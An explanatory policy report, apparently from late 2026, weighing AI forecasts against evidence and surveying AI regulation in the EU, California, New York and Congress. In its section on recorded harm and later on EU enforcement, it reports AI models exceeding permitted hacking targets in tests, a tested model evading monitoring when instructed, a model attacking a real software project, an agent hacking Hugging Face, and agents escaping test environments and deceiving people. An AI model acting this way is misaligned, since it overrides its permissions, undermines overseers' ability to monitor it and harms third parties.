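Predictions about self-driving cars have mostly been wrong about timing. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it opened a small service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. But its competitor Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The technology worked, but it spread city by city and far more slowly than Musk had promised.

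Radiology is a better example of an error in kind. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is too generous to his forecast, because radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Training them would still have been worthwhile even if AI could read images perfectly.

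In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in a year. In October 2025 he said the forecast was true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the company later gave that share for September 2026 in a securities filing.

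He did not make clear whose code he meant. The forecast failed by its deadline for the software industry as a whole, but it came true at Anthropic, which makes the tool, perhaps on time. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does, since Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing what Claude writes.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually described as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, are harder to score. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects several. Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then falls between March 2030 and December 2032,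 but "a few thousand" could also mean nine thousand, which would extend the forecast to 2049.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Wrong in date and scale |
| AI makes it pointless to train radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong in kind |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Met at Anthropic, missed for the industry |
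| 50% chance of AGI (Legg) | 2011 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" (Altman) | 2024 | About 2030 or later | No fixed deadline |

Amodei also wrote in 2024 that what he called "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have refuted the prediction. But he did describe what he meant, and one of his examples, an AI that could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, now exists. Whether AI has met his broader standard of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields is still open to argument.

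People who doubted AI have also been wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing far more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game. When its reasoning was preserved between steps, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

### Code, revenue and spending

AI's economic effects should show up early in programming, because programmers adopted it quickly and their work leaves detailed records. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

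A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *f* of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ 2.8).

The result is 1.3, a rise of 30%, if *f* is about 36%. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. Under these assumptions, even an AI that wrote code instantly would raise output by only about 56%. This is only an illustration, because the 180% is the top of the researchers' range, but it shows why someone who sees programmers producing nearly three times as much code may expect far too much from the whole company.

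Demand for AI is real. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). No start-up selling nanomaterials ever came close to that revenue. In the spring, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold each year. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third, and a year at that slower quarterly rate would multiply revenue by a little less than five.

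Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so it can meet those commitments only if it grows much more or keeps raising money. The commitments depend on future sales and are little evidence of what AI has already done for customers.

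Estimates of OpenAI's revenue depend heavily on how sales are counted. In September newspapers widely reported that the company was taking in $70 billion a year. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full. By OpenAI's usual method the total was about $50 billion, and it had hardly changed by the end of November. The trillion-dollar figure for nanotechnology's market had a more serious version of this problem, because some analysts counted the value of a whole car when only its coating used nanotechnology.

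Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have made larger commitments, totaling more than $3 trillion by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI.

Investors began to doubt that such spending would pay. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about financing and returns, but also about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. The fall is evidence that investors had expected too much profit too soon, but it doesn't show whether the models work.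 Anthropic released a better model four days after the Nasdaq's fall.

### Recorded harm and forecasts of catastrophe

Some harms from AI are already on record. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the centre did not think they were new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

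AI can also cause trouble that no user asked for. In July 2026 a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project, though the institute reported no resulting harm.

Forecasts of catastrophe go much further and usually depend on three claims: that AI will become far more capable, that it may pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that people may then be unable to stop it. No one can test the whole forecast in advance, but there is now some evidence on each claim.

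On capability, the main question is whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

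The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened its summary with "around twice as quickly" and no range. Omitting the range can turn a cautious estimate into a bolder claim even when no one lies.

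The evidence on unintended goals is mixed. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that better training can reduce the problem, at least in situations like the test. The results also show that the problem was still common, under those conditions, in a model that a leading company had recently released.

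In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, so monitoring remains useful for now. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, and it added stronger safeguards before release.

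This evidence comes from systems that exist, and researchers can repeat the experiments on the next model, so these risk claims are better supported than claims that rest on theory alone. But the evidence does not show that a catastrophe is likely. A model that exceeds its permissions in a test is very different from one that people cannot switch off, and nobody can turn the results into a reliable probability.

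### The case that the claims are inflated

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make the broadest attack in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for many different technologies, and that chatbots produce plausible sequences of words without understanding them. In their view, exaggeration helps companies justify replacing workers with cheaper and worse automation. They regard warnings of AI doom as another form of advertising, because the warnings imply that the product is very powerful.

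Bender and Hanna's best argument, made in a 2021 paper led by Deborah Raji, is that no finite set of questions can measure general ability. A benchmark samples particular tasks in a particular form, so a high score supports a claim about those tasks only. Results from 2026 support this. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 was a poor predictor of its performance on Bloom's open problems, and the best programming model fails about half the time when judged on whether a project would accept its code.

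The critics' description of AI systems as machines that only string words together has held up less well. A proof is valid or invalid whether or not its author understood it, and a computer can check which. If such a machine can settle a question that mathematicians could not answer for decades, the description is little help to a regulator trying to predict what it will be able to do next. The suspicion that warnings are a sales technique also needs evidence in each case. It doesn't explain why METR, which sells no chatbot, has criticised a company for being too reassuring.

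Belsunces Gonçalves criticises "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Ordinary hype concerns a product that will soon succeed or fail, but nobody can check deep hype's promise now, so the excitement can last long enough to attract investment year after year. Vagueness also helps sustain it, as promoters disagree about what AGI means, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI for some purposes by commercial success, as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

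This theory describes Altman's "few thousand days" very well, but it fits the narrower claims less well, because many of them set dates and scores that the models have since met or passed. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that ChatGPT's rapid adoption "blurred the line between fiction and fact" and so fed the hype. But if failures show that a promise was empty and successes only make the hype more persuasive, no result could count against the theory. A fairer test would be to ask what each claim's author would accept as failure.

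Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a position that is easier to check. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* separates generative AI, which often works, from software that is supposed to predict outcomes such as crime or a job applicant's performance, which often doesn't. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI will eventually transform the economy but expect this to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings as well as replace the steam engine.

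Narayanan and Kapoor's critique has held up best of the three against the evidence of 2026. The gap between coding activity and software releases is close to what they would predict. The main evidence against them is the speed of adoption. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and mathematicians' acknowledged use of AI rose sixfold in four months. They could answer that buying or trying a tool is different from reorganising a business around it, and that mathematics has few of the safety rules and legal duties that slow down a hospital. That answer is reasonable, but it will be weaker if the same growth spreads to hospitals, courts and banks.

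### The case that the dangers are understated

Hinton is one of the best-known people warning about AI's risks. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, and that there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and they wanted large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They said highly capable AI might arrive within the current decade or the next, but did not claim to know when.

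Later events have supported several of their specific concerns. They wrote that AI was making progress in hacking, that it was beginning to speed up AI research, and that tests could reveal a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the last point. Anyone who had used only the standard set-up would have underestimated what Astra could do, so a low score may mean that the testers have not yet found the right set-up.

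There is also evidence that companies can be too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the company's main pieces of evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered uninformative. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

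The weakest step in Bengio and colleagues' argument is the claim that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh" those of preparing too early. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance that a danger is real, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of preparations that would prevent it. At a chance of 1%, the loss has to be more than 100 times the cost. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for any of the three. If the loss is human extinction, almost any chance is enough to justify preparing, and the same calculation could have justified enormous spending against grey goo.

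The calculation therefore requires evidence that the danger could occur. For AI, tests in which models exceeded their permissions and signs of faster AI research provide some evidence, but not enough to estimate *p* even roughly. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to be careful with the dates he predicts, but it has little bearing on whether the tests are sound.

Bengio and colleagues propose requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Someone who thinks the forecasts are inflated could accept this, because the strictest rules would never apply if the capabilities never appeared. But the trigger is hard to define. A rule that took effect at a score of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have applied to GPT-6 Astra in one set-up and not in the other.

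## What AI rules have responded to so far

Lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a trigger for AI rules. Many other AI measures have little to do with the most powerful models and respond instead to fake nude images, unfair decisions about job applicants, or the price of electricity. In early December 2026, the main measures were as follows.

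| Measure | What prompted it | Who bears the burden | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Harm from automated decisions, some of it recorded | Makers and users of listed systems | Law, but main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT, and forecasts of severe harm | Model developers | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Recorded harm | Makers and users of such systems | In force since 2 December 2026 |
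| California's SB 53 | Forecasts of catastrophe | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Forecasts of catastrophe | Developers of the largest models | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal bills to override state AI laws | Promises of innovation, fear of conflicting rules | States, and in some drafts developers | None enacted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forecasts of catastrophe | Developers of advanced AI | Introduced, not enacted |
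| Local votes on data centres | Electricity bills, water use, pollution | Data-centre builders | Opponents won nearly all |

### Two kinds of European rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted AI by what people use it for. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put heavy duties on others that it called "high-risk". According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these now include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. In January 2021, three months before the proposal, the Dutch government had resigned because its tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm.

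ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal. Some governments had wanted to cover such models earlier, but the chapter was not final until December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

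Lawmakers could try ChatGPT and see its abilities for themselves, but the extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" were based more on forecasts. In September 2023, during negotiations, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted in her annual address a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The speech shows that the head of the Commission knew of the forecast, though it does not prove that the forecast caused the rule.

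Under the EU's AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

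A small staff exercises these strong powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises those requests for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants strict enforcement. The Commission is now using rules that forecasts helped produce to ask about incidents that have already happened.

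### Where the compute line falls

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the trigger for the extra duties. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Like particle size in the nanomaterial rules, this is a proxy threshold. Engineers estimate the number with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

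Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations for each one.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the company would have to notify the Commission. The extra text would probably make little difference to how dangerous the model was.

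The training total leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. For this model, each token of output takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If the model first writes 99,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, it uses 100 times as much computation and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total stays the same. Once customers had received 45 trillion tokens, the company would have used as much computation for answers as for training.

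Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU law, the old American reporting rule and Britain's voluntary code all base their duties on training and don't count the computation a model later uses to answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that spends longer on each answer. The numbers are illustrative, but spending more computation on each answer does reduce the training needed. Developers can also stay under the training threshold by reusing parts of existing models or fine-tuning a smaller one.

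DeepSeek's V3, the Chinese model behind the cheap chatbot that frightened Nvidia's investors in January 2025, shows another gap. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. If it used every parameter for every token, the total would be 18 times as high. The further training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 added little computation.

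A specialised model can be worrying even with much less training compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should classify ESM3, a model that designs proteins, as a systemic risk although it took only about 10²⁴ operations to train. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that, as an exception, the model poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

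The threshold may also catch too many models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass a threshold set for the technology of 2023. The Commission has a duty to update the threshold when necessary, but it had not committed to doing so, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still set it at 10²⁵. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that frontier models soon become ordinary, so a fixed threshold eventually catches small firms that can't afford to comply. He added that the first reasoning models escaped several thresholds altogether. He favoured regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI instead of individual models. Ball worked for a free-market research centre and for an organisation that promotes private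 oversight, but DeepSeek's numbers support his technical point.

The best defence of the threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will use before training starts. Nobody knows what the model will be able to do until afterwards, and even then tests may miss something. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper proposing that governments be able to pause AI development, calls compute an indirect proxy for risk but values it because it is objective and allows officials to act early.

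Without a numerical threshold, officials would have to apply the idea of systemic risk directly. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that in the AI Act this phrase is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for what regulators don't know. That criticism is fair, and it also explains why lawmakers wanted something they could count. The numerical threshold is a poor measure of danger but a tolerable way to decide which companies should answer questions, provided that the Commission adjusts it and uses its power to designate smaller models. The Commission has so far been slow to adjust it.

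### Postponing the high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which are its costlier part, mostly do not apply yet. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026, but they needed technical standards that explained how, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, those bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

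The EU therefore amended the law with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to which the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for systems such as CV-sorting software now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The package also simplified the duties of smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

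Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had criticised the act for demanding too much of high-risk systems. She found the changes "more cosmetic than real", because politicians spoke of simplification and competitiveness but mainly bought themselves time. The delay is some evidence that the original law was badly timed, since the EU set dates for duties before anyone had written the standards for meeting them. It is weaker evidence that the duties were aimed at the wrong uses, because software that rejects job applicants can do harm whether or not anyone exaggerates what AI will do next.

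Estimates of what these duties will cost depend on who made them. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the Commission's figure as €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the Commission put the yearly cost at about €29,000 for a system worth €170,000, or 17% of its value. The Commission had a reason to prefer low figures because it wanted its law to pass.

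The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that published Grady and Castro's warning about tech panics, estimated in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by nearly a fifth. Technology companies help to fund the centre's parent organisation. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the centre had misread their results. The study's 17% figure was a maximum for companies that took none of the required precautions already, and it applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of AI systems.

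CEPS had its own work to defend, but its objection is sound. Multiplying the highest cost for a risky system by spending on all systems overstates the cost under any plausible version of the law. Still, the smaller figures are also forecasts, and nobody can compare them with what companies spend while the main duties are on hold.

### California and New York

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful AI models, would have required developers to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that has been in force since 1 January 2026.

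SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each such model before releasing it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

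New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Hochul's version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

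Both laws respond to forecasts of disaster, since no advanced AI model was known to have caused one on that scale when the governors signed them. If those forecasts are inflated, the companies have lost little, because the largest developers already published safety plans and Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws are too weak if the forecasts are right, because neither lets the state stop a dangerous release.

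The revenue test partly addresses Ball's objection by limiting the heaviest duties to firms that can afford them. But the laws still cover developers based on training compute, so a company that built a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations would not have to report anything to either state.

### What senators heard

Congress has held many hearings on AI and passed few rules. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a view of AI and grouped them into themes.

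She found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first was that AI would bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

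The largest number came from an academic, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who told the senators that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the American stock market. Leach notes that Russell did not explain the figure. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* contains a similar one. In it, he supposed that AI would give everyone in the world a comfortable standard of living, which would add about $675 trillion a year to the world economy. Dividing by an interest rate of 5% gives $13.5 quadrillion. That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI would make everyone comfortable.

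The second idea was that AI is inevitable. An Nvidia executive said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal doubted that a pause in development would ever happen. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that heavy regulation would help China.

Leach did all the study's coding herself, reports no check by a second reader and does not count how often each idea appeared, so the quotations could be striking but not typical. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten from industry made up either about half or five eighths of the total. Her starting point, that AI only copies patterns and does not learn, has become harder to defend now that mathematicians have received new proofs from AI.

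More importantly, the study covers what people said rather than what Congress did. Leach concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. But at the first hearing Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan for such licences, which never became law. The hearings are good evidence that senators repeated witnesses' speculative claims without the qualifications, but since there was hardly any policy, they are poor evidence that those claims shaped it.

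### The attempts to override the states

Since 2025, Republican leaders and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how supporters of the freeze tried again that autumn. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

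An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed all these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Only Congress can override them outright, although courts may strike some down for other reasons.

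In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and make large developers disclose and address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

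A Senate draft in September went further in both directions. It would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the main ones had passed by early December.

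Supporters of an override say that conflicting state laws will slow American companies in a race with China. For the most powerful models, the state laws conflict little so far, because Hochul's changes brought New York's law close to California's. The drafts also show that an override need not weaken the rules, since a federal power to block a model would be far stronger than anything in SB 53. An override would weaken them if no federal rules replaced the state laws, and the budget bill of 2025 came close to doing that.

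The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation but points out that it would have to survive Trump's veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the states will keep their different laws for now, but that a federal standard has become more likely.

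### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to the bill's list of traits. If systems that millions of people already use have those traits, a bill meant to ban a hypothetical machine would also ban existing products. By this report's standards, that would be the wrong target and the wrong weight. Reason opposes most regulation of business, but this objection concerns the bill's wording and does not depend on how dangerous AI is.

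In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency," according to Newsweek. It also makes sense to include precursors in a ban, because people might lose control of a superintelligent system, and a ban that took effect only once one existed would come too late. Reynolds described the same difficulty with a ban on assemblers, which would either miss the research that led to them or cover much of the chip industry.

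In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban comes closer to addressing the danger that worries researchers most, but it needs a careful definition. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Congress would have to define how much AI help in building the next model is too much.

A bill that has not passed places no burden on anyone. It shows that forecasts of catastrophe can lead politicians to propose sweeping rules, which is part of the warning drawn from nanotechnology, but it is not yet evidence that such rules become law.

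### Votes against data centres

The clearest backlash against AI has come from people who live near data centres. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota.

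Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. These objections don't depend on believing that AI will cure cancer or kill everyone. Inflated claims may still have contributed indirectly to the opposition. Technology companies have promised trillions of dollars for data centres because they and their investors expect AI to earn enormous profits, and that spending brings construction to small towns.

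Whether a measure is misdirected depends on its details. A data centre is the right target for complaints about its own noise or exhaust. If the problem is the cost of new power lines, making the company pay for them would address it more precisely than refusing permission to build. A ban in one town may also move the data centre to the next. Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost of these measures, which would include lost tax revenue and jobs as well as delays for the companies.

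Congress has done less about the same complaints. In late September it seemed likely to pass only one AI measure before the elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres then helped the Democrats win, according to a Financial Times report cited in Uuk's newsletter.

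### Forecasts and recorded harm

Lawmakers have been stricter with harms that have already occurred than with forecast ones. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The final Omnibus law banned AI systems that make such images without the person's consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The Commission's original proposal had not covered them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2.

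These laws are easy to target because the harm is well defined and the victims can be identified. But the victims had already suffered by the time the EU acted, and waiting for a first case before making a rule would be a poor way to deal with an incident that kills thousands.

Rules prompted by forecasts have mostly required a few rich companies to write reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governors vetoed or softened the stricter state bills. So the alarming claims have influenced what politicians say and propose far more than what companies must do.

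The incidents of 2026 have blurred the difference between the two groups. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, defended the AI Act by pointing to agents that had escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Negotiators had included a warning about "unintended issues of control" in the act's preamble when such issues were still largely a prediction. Serious incidents of the kind that must be reported under the act have now occurred, but there is no evidence yet that the reporting duty has prevented any.

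### Promises that weakened rules

Exaggerated promises can also persuade lawmakers to regulate less. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had high hopes for Mistral, a start-up founded that April, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Both companies had warned that strict rules would hold back European AI. The final law kept binding duties, but they were light for most models. Mistral became a substantial company, while Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models within a year of the proposal.

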